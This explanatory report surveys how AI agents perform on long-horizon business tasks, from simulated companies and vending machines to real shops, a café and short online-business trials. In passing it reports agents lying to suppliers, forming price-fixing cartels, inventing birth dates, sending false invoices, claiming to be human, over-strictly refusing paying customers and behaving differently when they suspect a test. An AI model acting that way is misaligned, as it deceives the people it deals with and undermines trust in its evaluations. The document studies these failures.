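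The two figures of just over two hours come from entirely different work and are so close partly by luck. But both suggest that OpenAI's agents had a horizon on real jobs between a tenth and a thirtieth of their horizon on METR's tasks. The result for Fable 5.2 suggests that newer models can close some of that gap quickly. If horizons on freelance work doubled every 3.6 months, an agent starting at 2 hours 15 minutes would need about 15 months to reach forty hours. That lag is a serious problem for a forecast of next year but makes little difference to a forecast of the next decade.

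### Results that arrive within days

The supplier plan is much like a freelance project. An agent comparing offers or writing a budget case has to work out what the reader wants from incomplete instructions, and it gets no score along the way. If agents can do that for a design client, they can probably learn to do it for a finance director. TasteVal's results are relevant to the supplier trial. If each trial lasts three months, and a good experimenter can learn from one trial what someone else would need two to find out, the organisation saves three months.

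But the same skill helps little with the main decision, the choice of supplier, because that choice doesn't allow a series of attempts. Opus 5.5 did well in TasteVal because it needed less experimenting to get to a good answer. At 2.3 times the efficiency, it would take about 17 hours to get the result that took the best expert 40.

None of the tests includes a wait of that kind, and in some cases the researchers excluded it on purpose. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that people must wait to evaluate, such as search engine optimisation, which can take months to affect a website's ranking. They also left out projects that required dealing with other people. TasteVal stopped every run after five days at most. By excluding uncertain outcomes, OpenAI may have removed some tasks whose value would become clear only later, but it did not say how many.

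The researchers had good reasons for these choices, since a benchmark that takes three years to produce a score would be obsolete before anyone could use it. But because of the exclusions, a rising score is evidence that models do better work on vague assignments, and only weak evidence that they make better decisions about distant results.

How the work is judged also matters, and most of these studies relied on experts' opinions rather than later results. METR's staff scored Opus 5.5's evaluation designs within about two months of the model's release, so they could not have known which designs would be valuable after a year of use. The reviewers of freelance projects could judge whether a client would accept a logo, but not whether it would help the client's business. For many jobs the client's acceptance is enough, but in the supplier plan, a persuasive budget case for the wrong company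 would do more harm than a clumsy one, because the managers would be more likely to approve it.

An agent trained to please expert reviewers might therefore improve on all of these tests while getting no better at choosing suppliers. It might just as easily improve at both, since experts usually approve of a case because it has qualities that tend to go with success, such as realistic prices and checked references. Researchers could measure how often the experts' first impressions turn out to be right. METR could keep the evaluation designs from November 2026, let its staff use the more promising ones for a year, and then see whether the designs that first scored highest proved most useful.

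## How well do AI agents run a simulated company for a year or more?

Researchers have built several simulated companies in which costs come early, income comes late and the market changes. One of the most detailed is NovaMind, a software company that CEO-BENCH simulates for 500 days.

### Five hundred days at NovaMind

NovaMind sells subscriptions and starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent's score is the company's cash on day 500. If the balance drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. Chen and colleagues give the agent 34 tools, which let it set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add computing capacity and negotiate with large customers. It can also search 19 database tables of orders, payments, cancellations and support requests. The agent can take any number of steps in each simulated week before running a command that moves the clock forward.

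The market has 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality at each price, and the agent can see neither. Some groups stay hidden until the agent pays for market research. Competitors improve their products, which raises customers' expectations. The economy also goes through good and bad spells, which the agent learns about only from late, averaged figures.

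At the start of each week, the software deletes the agent's history, keeping only its instructions and a memory file that the agent writes. A full run is therefore a series of about 71 short sessions linked by notes, as the supplier plan would be.

### How spending turns into cash

Suppose the agent decides to spend $6,000 a day on improving the product for one group of customers. The effect reaches the bank balance in stages:

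1. The money leaves the account the same day.
2. The product gets better for that group, at a rate proportional to ln(1 + x/5,000), where x is the daily spending in dollars. Doubling the spending to $12,000 speeds up the improvement by only about 55%.
3. New people subscribe if the quality is above their minimum for the price. Existing customers make the same comparison on their monthly billing day and cancel if no plan is good enough.
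4. Customers' satisfaction gradually catches up with the quality.
5. Satisfied customers improve the company's reputation, so each dollar of advertising attracts more people.
6. Those people's payments arrive on their own billing days, weeks after the original spending.

The fourth stage follows a simple formula:

S(today) = λ × S(yesterday) + (1 − λ) × (quality − required quality)

S is satisfaction, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it changes. If λ were 0.9, a sudden drop in quality would take about a week to have half its effect on satisfaction.

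Cutting customer support raises the company's balance at once, but complaints then pile up, customers cancel when their next bill is due, and the angriest ones damage the company's reputation. A good investment can lower the balance in the short run. In the best run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cash fell to roughly $626,000 by day 30 and finished at $12.6 million. An agent that took the early drop in cash as proof of a mistake would have stopped investing too soon.

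Competitors also react to what the agent does. When they catch up, they can cancel out a fifth to a half of the general improvements it has built up. They find it harder to copy improvements aimed at one group.

### Most runs ended in bankruptcy

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. The table shows some of the results from July 2026.

| Model | Bankrupt runs | Cash at the end of the best run |
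|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12,630,078 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11,313,982 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2,399,209 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,346 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,126 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,260 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | $0 |
| Rule-based program | – | $15,756,408 |

Only the first three models finished any run with more money than they started with, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Picking the best of three runs also overstates how well the models perform. GPT-5.6 Sol made over $11 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. An investor with money in all three of those companies would have done well, but an organisation changing its supplier gets only one attempt.

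Caution alone did not work either. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 survived every run but lost most of the money even in their best ones. Claude Opus 4.7 turned early to cutting costs and waiting, and its best run ended with about $71,000. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through a run but couldn't keep the company profitable.

The rule-based program in the last row uses no AI model. On the first day it prices its three plans at $12, $25 and $55 a month, and it never changes them. It serves one group of customers, spending $6,000 a day on product development for them and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to them. It adjusts computing capacity to match recent use and stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research, ignores social media and never negotiates. If it spent $7,050 a day on development, advertising and basic support and had no revenue,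 its cash would fall to the $100,000 limit in about four months, not counting the cost of computing capacity.

The comparison is not quite fair to the agents. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the program on the same sequence of random events that the agents faced, and reported the best. Someone running a real company couldn't test policies this way. The program also knew which advertising channel worked best for its customers, which the agents had to work out. Still, its result shows that steady investment in one group could make a lot of money without reacting cleverly to events, and most of the agents didn't find or keep to such a policy.

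The dollar amounts also changed a lot between versions of the test. In June, *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reported results from an earlier version. Fable 5's best run ended with $47.1 million, nearly four times the July figure and three times what the program made in July. Chen and colleagues noted at the time that one of Fable 5's runs had stopped because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 had sometimes stood in for it in the others. GPT-5.5 was among the three profitable models in June but not in July. With only two or three runs per model, the broad groups are more reliable than the exact order. The July table also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it covers only models from the first half of 2026.

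Chen and colleagues estimate that NovaMind could earn up to about $2.2 billion. They assume that it wins and keeps customers in all 26 groups, then roughly halve the result to allow for delays and friction. No one has shown a strategy that earns close to that much. The study had no human players, so it can't show whether an experienced manager would have beaten Fable 5.

### What the better agents did

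To find out what was associated with success, Chen and colleagues compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with three models that went bankrupt in every run. The two stronger models put more of their advertising money into the channel that was actually best for each group. The three weaker models put less than 20% there, which is the share expected from random guessing. The stronger models also forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead much more accurately, and their notes contained more contingency plans, which the researchers measured by counting the word "if".

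That count is crude, and with five models it is hard to tell which of these abilities caused the success. The forecasts are the most relevant to longer plans. An agent that can't predict next month's cash is unlikely to predict in month 12 how a new supplier will be doing in month 30, but a good four-week forecast doesn't show that an agent can see that far ahead.

The agents also differed in how long they kept adapting. Fable 5 was still revising its plans late in its best run, while Opus 4.8 tried many things early on and became passive once it had a comfortable amount of cash. Fable 5 also spent 88% of its development money on particular customer groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20.

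Length was only part of the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still finished with less than $1 million. They conclude that models coordinate decisions poorly even when the goal is short-term. Fifty days may also be too short for most investments to pay off, since Fable 5's best full-length run was far below its starting balance on day 30. But an agent that realised this could have kept most of its money by spending very little. Removing the competitors made the full-length task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a changing market accounts for much of the difficulty.

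The software used to run the models also affected their performance. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when they ran the company through Claude Code and Codex, their developers' coding tools, than through the researchers' minimal set-up. They took fewer steps per simulated day in the coding tools, perhaps because the tools' built-in instructions are meant for software engineering.

### A year with a vending machine

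In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the business is much smaller. An agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, restocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Andon Labs also tests agents in real businesses, and it used its experience with real vending machines to add suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

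Agents have become much steadier at this kind of work. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested an earlier version of the simulation, and every model had runs that failed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in long digressions from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with when a model's working memory filled up. The leading agents on the new version tend to keep working at a constant rate all year and to buy stock cheaply, by bargaining hard or finding better suppliers.

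The table combines results that Andon Labs published in September with two from November, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Developer | Average balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
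| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

Running a vending machine is a weaker test of long plans than NovaMind because feedback comes quickly. If an agent prices water too high, sales drop the next day. Once it has found decent suppliers and popular products, it can make money by repeating the same routine. Chen and colleagues point out that Fable 5's balance on this test grew fairly steadily after a rough start.

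In the arena version, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another, trade or compete. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 not to sell drinks for less than $2.15. GPT-5.6 Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's sales of water fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. This could not happen in a software task with a fixed set of tests. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes four later games between newer models. GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, about $3,900 less than it made without rivals.

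Some of the profits came from lying. In one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for a soda, when it was really paying $1.35. The new supplier matched the invented price. A real wholesaler might have done the same, or might have asked to see an invoice and refused to deal with the agent again. Chen and colleagues similarly object that the benchmark's suppliers, which are played by a language model, can reward promises that a real firm would not believe. A high score on Vending-Bench 2 may therefore partly reflect skill at persuading another AI, which would be less useful with a suspicious person. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues built most of NovaMind's market from explicit formulas.

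### The top model in twelfth place

Some newer and generally stronger models earned less than older ones. Opus 5.5 made $1,947 less than Opus 5, but that may be chance, since the gap is smaller than the $2,094 margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 5's average. The Fable models' results are less likely to be due to chance. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) found that Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs on tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails, as many as Opus 5. But Fable 5.1 earned only about half as much as Opus 5 from the vending machine.

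Fable 5.2 came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. However, it leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of general ability, with a score of 65, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

One reason is that Fable 5.2 suspected it was being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account of the runs. The model recalled the benchmark's paper, including that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a fixed sensitivity to price. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more for goods than it needed to. Andon Labs thinks the model's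 reluctance to take risks explains only part of the low score. The model also bargained weakly and had trouble keeping track of earlier events.

This suspicion makes the score hard to interpret, because the score reflects both the agent's skill at running a business and its guesses about the test. Those guesses could raise or lower the score. Fable 5.2 ordered too little because it suspected a trap, but it could also have set better prices by knowing how the simulator calculates sales, which a real shopkeeper wouldn't know. Honesty is just as hard to judge. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected price-fixing about thirty times in the arena, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. The newer model may be more honest, or it may sometimes have thought that someone was checking. In real work, an agent with the same suspicion might mistake a supplier's bankruptcy for a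 trick and do nothing about it.

### Bad clients and unsold stock

Other simulated companies test more specific parts of long plans. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 12 models $200,000 and a firm that does contract work, to run for a simulated year. Each model did this three times. About a third of the jobs come from clients whose projects grow so much after the agent accepts them that the deadline is almost impossible to meet. These clients pay well, and the agent can identify them only from its record of failed jobs. It sees only its last 20 turns, so it will soon forget the bad clients unless it writes their names in its notes.

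Only five models made a profit on average. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million, and GLM-5 finished with $1.21 million while costing about an eleventh as much to run. Accepting bad clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies, yet about two-thirds of the runs had no list of clients to avoid. Use of the notes was the strongest predictor of success. The best models chose one or two good clients early on. Each completed job made the next one for the same client quicker, and within about 60 days those models were well ahead. A supplier plan can similarly depend on early choices, such as which managers an agent consults first.

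*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses real listings from the trading site Alibaba.com to simulate a market for an import and export business. The agent has to buy stock before it knows what will sell, and it pays fines if it trades in a country without approval. Fifteen models did ten runs each, starting each run with $80,000, and 51% of the runs lost money. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the older models, had the highest average, at $188,488. The best strategy designed by experts made $436,195 using only information the agents could also see, so it is a fairer comparison than NovaMind's rule-based program.

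Some agents recovered well from their mistakes. On day 19 of one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 in stock, some of which was hardly selling. It sold off the slow products, paused its advertising and made buyers pay for shipping and tariffs, which left it with enough cash to continue. It noticed the problem within weeks, while it could still sell the stock.

### Do longer time horizons go with bigger profits?

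Few models have both a published time horizon and a score in a simulated company. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, according to METR, and made $8,018 on Vending-Bench 2. GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week and made $15,515. So a horizon a little over three times as long went with about twice the profit. GPT-5.6 Sol made $9,619, but its horizon could be anywhere from 11 to 270 hours, so it adds little to the comparison.

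Scores on Vending-Bench 2 also follow a different trend from time horizons. Andon Labs found in September that the best score was rising linearly, by about $822 a month, whereas time horizons grow exponentially. At that rate, the best score would rise by about $3,000, or a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's total, in the 3.6 months that a time horizon now takes to double. This may be partly because a single vending machine can sell only so many drinks, however good the agent is.

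In July, Import AI (2026) reported success rates on the Remote Labor Index, the collection of freelance projects, of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Fable 5. The three models rank in the same order on CEO-BENCH but not on Vending-Bench 2, where GPT-5.5 made $7,524 and Fable 5 about $5,700. Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra but earned 38% less from its vending machine. Results also differ between the simulated companies. Opus 4.8 was one of the three profitable models on CEO-BENCH but had poor financial results in Business Arena, where it was the best at answering customers. He and colleagues likewise found large gaps in profit between models with similar scores on standard tests.

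Among models released a year or two apart, those with longer horizons have also had better business results. Agents that used to lose track of a vending machine now run it profitably. But among models released within a few months of each other, a longer horizon or a higher general score is a poor predictor of which will make more money. How much risk a model takes, whether it treats the task as a possible test, and the software around it can all outweigh the difference in ability.

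### What a simulated year leaves out

A year in a simulator is very different from a calendar year, though it has the same number of days. When the agent at NovaMind ends a week, the program calculates what happened and starts the next one. In YC-Bench, the clock jumps to the next scheduled event, such as payday or the halfway point of a job. Something always prompts the agent to act, so it never has to remember, after four quiet months, to write to an old supplier before Friday. The same model also does the work from beginning to end.

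The simulated companies also give an agent more chances to learn from repetition than the supplier plan does. NovaMind's customers go through 16 monthly billing dates in 500 days, so an agent that misjudges the first can do better at the second. The supplier plan has three budget rounds, one renewal and one clear result. An agent could be excellent at improving over 16 rounds and still make the wrong choice when it has only one chance.

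The goal stays fixed too. NovaMind never gets a new owner who wants market share instead of cash, never merges with another company, and never loses half its budget to another department. The end date is also known in advance. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished their best runs with no customers, but Chen and colleagues rank them third and second because only cash counts. A real software company with $11 million and no customers would alarm its owners.

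The markets change, but only within rules that the designers wrote. Competitors improve and tariffs rise, and an agent can learn roughly how often. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced the product to a single measure of quality and left out legal compliance, security and raising money. Scalyr's founders recovered from losing their largest customer by realising that a minor feature was their real advantage, but an agent at NovaMind can't make such a discovery because the product has no features.

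Pan and colleagues defend simulation as the right place to start. An agent that makes mistakes in a live business can waste real money, mislead customers and break the law, and nobody can undo the losses. Researchers also can't keep a real market constant while they test 15 models. In Business Arena, they can save the whole company at a difficult moment and let different agents continue from there. They can also trace each gain or loss to the decision behind it, which a manager can rarely do from a real company's annual accounts. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash made a 31.5% margin on a product it priced carefully for Brazil, and lost 37% on another because it underestimated the delivery cost.

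They also checked whether the arena rewards good judgement or tricks. A policy that chose products using evidence about demand finished $63,600 ahead of the better of two crude alternatives, which were buying in bulk blindly and buying only the cheapest goods. This is good evidence that the scores reflect commercial skill inside the arena, but it can't show how well that skill would transfer to selling to real buyers.

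These arguments justify using simulators to compare agents and find their weaknesses. They also suggest that a bad result is more informative than a good one. An agent that forgets which clients cheated it in YC-Bench will probably forget them in a real firm with the same kind of notes, unless suspicion or unsuitable software caused the failure. A good result is less informative because the agent hasn't had to deal with a new boss or an idle quarter.

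He and his colleagues offer a further defence, that a newly invented simulation is free of contamination, meaning that models can't have learned about it in training. That was true when they wrote it, but Fable 5.2's memory of the vending-machine paper shows that this protection doesn't always last. Designers can change the products, prices and customers for each new generation of models, though an agent may still recognise the kind of test.

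## What happens when AI agents run in real time for weeks or months?

Andon Labs, which built the vending-machine simulation, also puts agents in charge of real businesses. Deliveries take days, the agent can't rerun a bad month, and no program skips the time between events. Most of these businesses have lost money. New businesses run by people often lose money too, and there is no identical business under a human manager to compare them with, so the reasons for the failures are more informative than the losses.

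### The shop in Anthropic's office

Project Vend began in 2025 as a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office, set up to test whether a model could work for days or weeks without people stepping in. An agent called Claudius, a modified version of Claude, bought the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the messaging service Slack, while Andon Labs handled the physical work. The first phase lasted about a month. Anthropic reported that Claudius lost money, claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

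In the second phase, according to The Decoder, discounts fell by about 80%, Claudius gave away half as many items, and the shop started to make money. But Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed several things at once. AllMind's *Project Vend* lists newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 in place of Sonnet 3.7), web search, tools for tracking customers and stock, and two more agents, one of which acted as chief executive and set goals for Claudius. Better models probably helped, but any model is less likely to sell an item at a loss if it can look up what the item cost.

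In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the office machine was doing so well after six months that it became a bit boring, and that after a year humans probably couldn't do much better. Petersson has an obvious interest in making it look good. Another machine, for which Andon Labs supplied the hardware and software, went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

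Real vending machines, like the simulated one, also give quick feedback. The businesses that Andon Labs opened in 2026 are harder.

### A shop with a three-year lease

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, in April 2026. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), Stan reports that the company signed a three-year lease and gave $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit to Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock of books, candles and games, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

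By August the shop had made sales but no profit. According to Slashdot, a reporter from the news site SFGATE visited in September and found that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing for Andon Labs. If that is partly true, the shop could be worth keeping open at a loss, and its balance would be a weaker measure of Luna's skill.

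The dismissal in August is the best-documented failure. One employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but the employee kept arriving late. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

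This was mostly a failure of memory. Luna needed only a reason to look up a document it already had, not a better policy or more evidence. A person who manages a shop every day would be reminded of the rule each time the employee walked in late.

People also do more at Andon Market than "AI-run" suggests. They formally employ the staff and help with some decisions. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna describes making dozens of decisions a day about orders, prices and schedules, mostly without human input, and asking "the Board" for help with broken tools and strategic uncertainties. Strategic uncertainties matter most in a plan that takes years, so even if the shop became profitable, it would be hard to tell how much of the strategy was Luna's.

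### Seven months at a Stockholm café

Andon Labs' café opened in Stockholm on 18 April 2026. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, managed the café, and humans worked as baristas. Mona started with a budget of just over $21,000. According to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026), the café sold about $5,700 of food and drink in its first two weeks and had 50 to 80 customers a day. Less than $5,000 of the budget remained, although The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs.

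Mona handled the setup well. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. These jobs are largely separate and each has a clear end, much like the tasks METR uses to measure horizons.

Mona did worse at the daily routine. It ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, Mona could no longer take it into account.

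Lost memory doesn't explain every failure. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. In June, Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reported more mistakes, including forgetting to order cinnamon buns and a delivery that arrived at 5 a.m. to a locked door.

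By November the café's main problem was a lack of customers. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. Even at $15 each, nine purchases would bring in $135, a third of the roughly $400 a day the café took in during its first two weeks. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café earned.

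Many of the first customers came out of curiosity, and the novelty has probably worn off. That was partly outside Mona's control, but it was predictable, and a good manager would have used the busy weeks to win regular customers. If Mona had ordered perfectly since May, the café would have wasted less money but still had too few customers.

### Radio stations and the AI Village

Andon Labs also has agents running radio stations, a project IntuitionLabs lists as Andon FM. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) covers the stations along with the shop, the café and the vending machines. Across all of them, it reports poor long-term planning, lying, collusion and agents that people could easily manipulate.

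In the AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, several agents from different developers each have a computer and share a group chat. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they collected about $2,000 in roughly a month. Later they organised a story reading in a San Francisco park, which about two dozen people attended. Sage sets a new goal every few days or weeks, so although the Village has run for a long time, the agents have not had to follow one plan for more than a few weeks.

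### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The newest models have had much shorter trials. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 per business. The agents came up with their own business ideas and had a bank account, a debit card, email, a browser and web hosting. They had to deliver within 24 hours, offer easy refunds and avoid pitching to strangers (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses opened on 30 November 2026, ran for 77 hours and lost money.

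| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only about $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) attributes that conclusion more to pessimism than to data. The agents were supposed to work without human help, but Astra requested help 21 times. Gemini 4 Neon was more independent, but it twice entered invented birth dates on forms and promised customers things it did not have.

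Claude Fable 5.2 sold energy reports for building permits, funeral programmes, a translation and a Christmas product, but spent too much on advertising. Its funeral business earned $338 from two sales but lost $503, so it must have spent about $841. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. If 4% had bought something, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, and Fable's five businesses would have lost about $70 in total instead of $1,013, ignoring the cost of filling the extra orders. This supports Andon Labs' view that models are getting close to running a profitable business. None of these figures includes the cost of running the models.

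But 77 hours is too short to show whether any of the business plans was good. A business that averages three sales every 77 hours, or about 340 a year, still has a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of selling nothing in its first 77 hours, so some of the ten businesses with no sales may have had a workable idea. Fable's Christmas business made four sales, which is consistent with a true average of anywhere from one to ten per 77 hours. It would also lose most of its customers in January.

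Over such a short period, a plan's costs also appear before most of its benefits. A new business pays for its website and first advertisements at once, while repeat customers, recommendations and reviews take weeks or months. Even the most profitable run in CEO-BENCH lost money at first, and a ranking after three days favours an agent that leaves its money in the bank, as Astra nearly did. MMM-Bench is better evidence about execution, because an invented birth date or a rejected customer is a mistake however long the business lasts.

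Bottleneck Labs ran similar trials earlier in the year. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app. It made several useful changes to the code, but spent most of the day searching for a way to reach customers, gained five users and earned nothing. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 each for 72 hours, and again none earned anything. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8's messages, it sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. (Bottleneck Labs cancelled them.)

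Almost all of the seven agents also chose to sleep for most of the time, and Meta's Muse slept for over 40 hours without a break. Waiting is sometimes right, as it would be for most of the supplier plan, but Muse spent more than half of its three days asleep without making a sale.

### Which failures have newer models reduced?

| Trial | Poor execution | Lost memory or context | Poor strategy | Outside events |
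|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Selling below cost | Claiming to be human, perhaps | Generous discounts | Employees trying to trick the agent |
| Andon Market | Slow response to lateness | Forgotten attendance policy | Stock that few people wanted | Little passing trade, perhaps |
| Stockholm café | Eggs without a stove; late bread orders | Repeated orders | Too few regular customers | Fading novelty |
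| Bottleneck Labs' trials | Long sleeps | No clear case | Spam and false invoices | Blocked email accounts |
| MMM-Bench | Rejected customers; invented birth dates | No clear case | Too much advertising, or too little | Christmas demand |

Some of these failures fit more than one category. An agent might give away stock because its strategy is poor or because it has forgotten its costs.

Execution has probably improved most. Claudius became much better at holding its prices, though it also had new tools and a boss. Fable 5.2 made 11 sales in 77 hours, whereas Bottleneck Labs' seven older models made none in 72. The larger budget and the rules may explain part of the difference. Every sale in MMM-Bench came through Google ads, and the ban on contacting strangers prevented the spam that had wasted the older agents' time.

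Memory has improved less completely. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* finds that recent models handle thousands of turns better than earlier ones but still perform worse as the record grows. Luna and Mona, both 2026 agents, forgot things that mattered. The evidence on strategy is weakest, because the shop and café trials have not been repeated with different models, and MMM-Bench has had only one round.

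### Late results and the longest run

People made the most important changes of plan. When Project Vend's first phase lost money, Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced the model, added tools and appointed the AI chief executive. At Andon Market, Luna reconsidered the employee's future after months of lateness, but only when Andon Labs told it to. Mona did change its orders when fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, but that problem took only days to appear, and Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes even though the sandwiches needed fresh ones.

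None of these is a clear case of an agent reworking its strategy, unprompted, because of a result that took months to arrive. Agents may still be able to do this, since few have run long enough to get such a result and their supervisors had good reason to step in early.

The longest continuous run is the vending machine in Anthropic's office, which had operated for about a year by June 2026, though the model running it changed during that time. A year contains at most one annual budget round, compared with three in the supplier plan. The agents had a quarterly sales target of $15,000, and AllMind reports that at one point they had reached about 18% of it. But missing a target set by another agent is a much milder test than asking a finance director for a second year's money.

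The café had been open for almost seven months when Tuutti reported on it, and Andon Market had been open for about five when SFGATE visited. Andon Market's lease is as long as the supplier plan and runs until about spring 2029. Some months before then, Andon Labs and whichever model is managing the shop will have to decide whether to renew the lease.

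## How far ahead can people or AI systems foresee enough to plan?

Whether a shop manager is right to renew a lease for three years depends on future customers, rents and competitors. The decision can go wrong because the manager overlooks available evidence or because the evidence doesn't exist yet. In the second case, a more skilled planner, human or AI, would do little better. How much a capable AI could gain from planning years ahead therefore depends on which cause is more common.

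### Forecasts five, ten and 25 years ahead

For the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored specialists' forecasts of political and economic events up to five years ahead. The specialists struggled to beat either experts from other fields or a simple extrapolation of how often leaders, policies and economic indicators had changed in the past. Accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, but how fast it fell depended on the region, the period and the subject.

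Good records of longer forecasts are rare. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that many old long-range forecasts were too imprecise to score. One exception is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which reports the results of questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 and could not fully score until 2022. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions.

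The study used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

| Question | How often change happened | Score from the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
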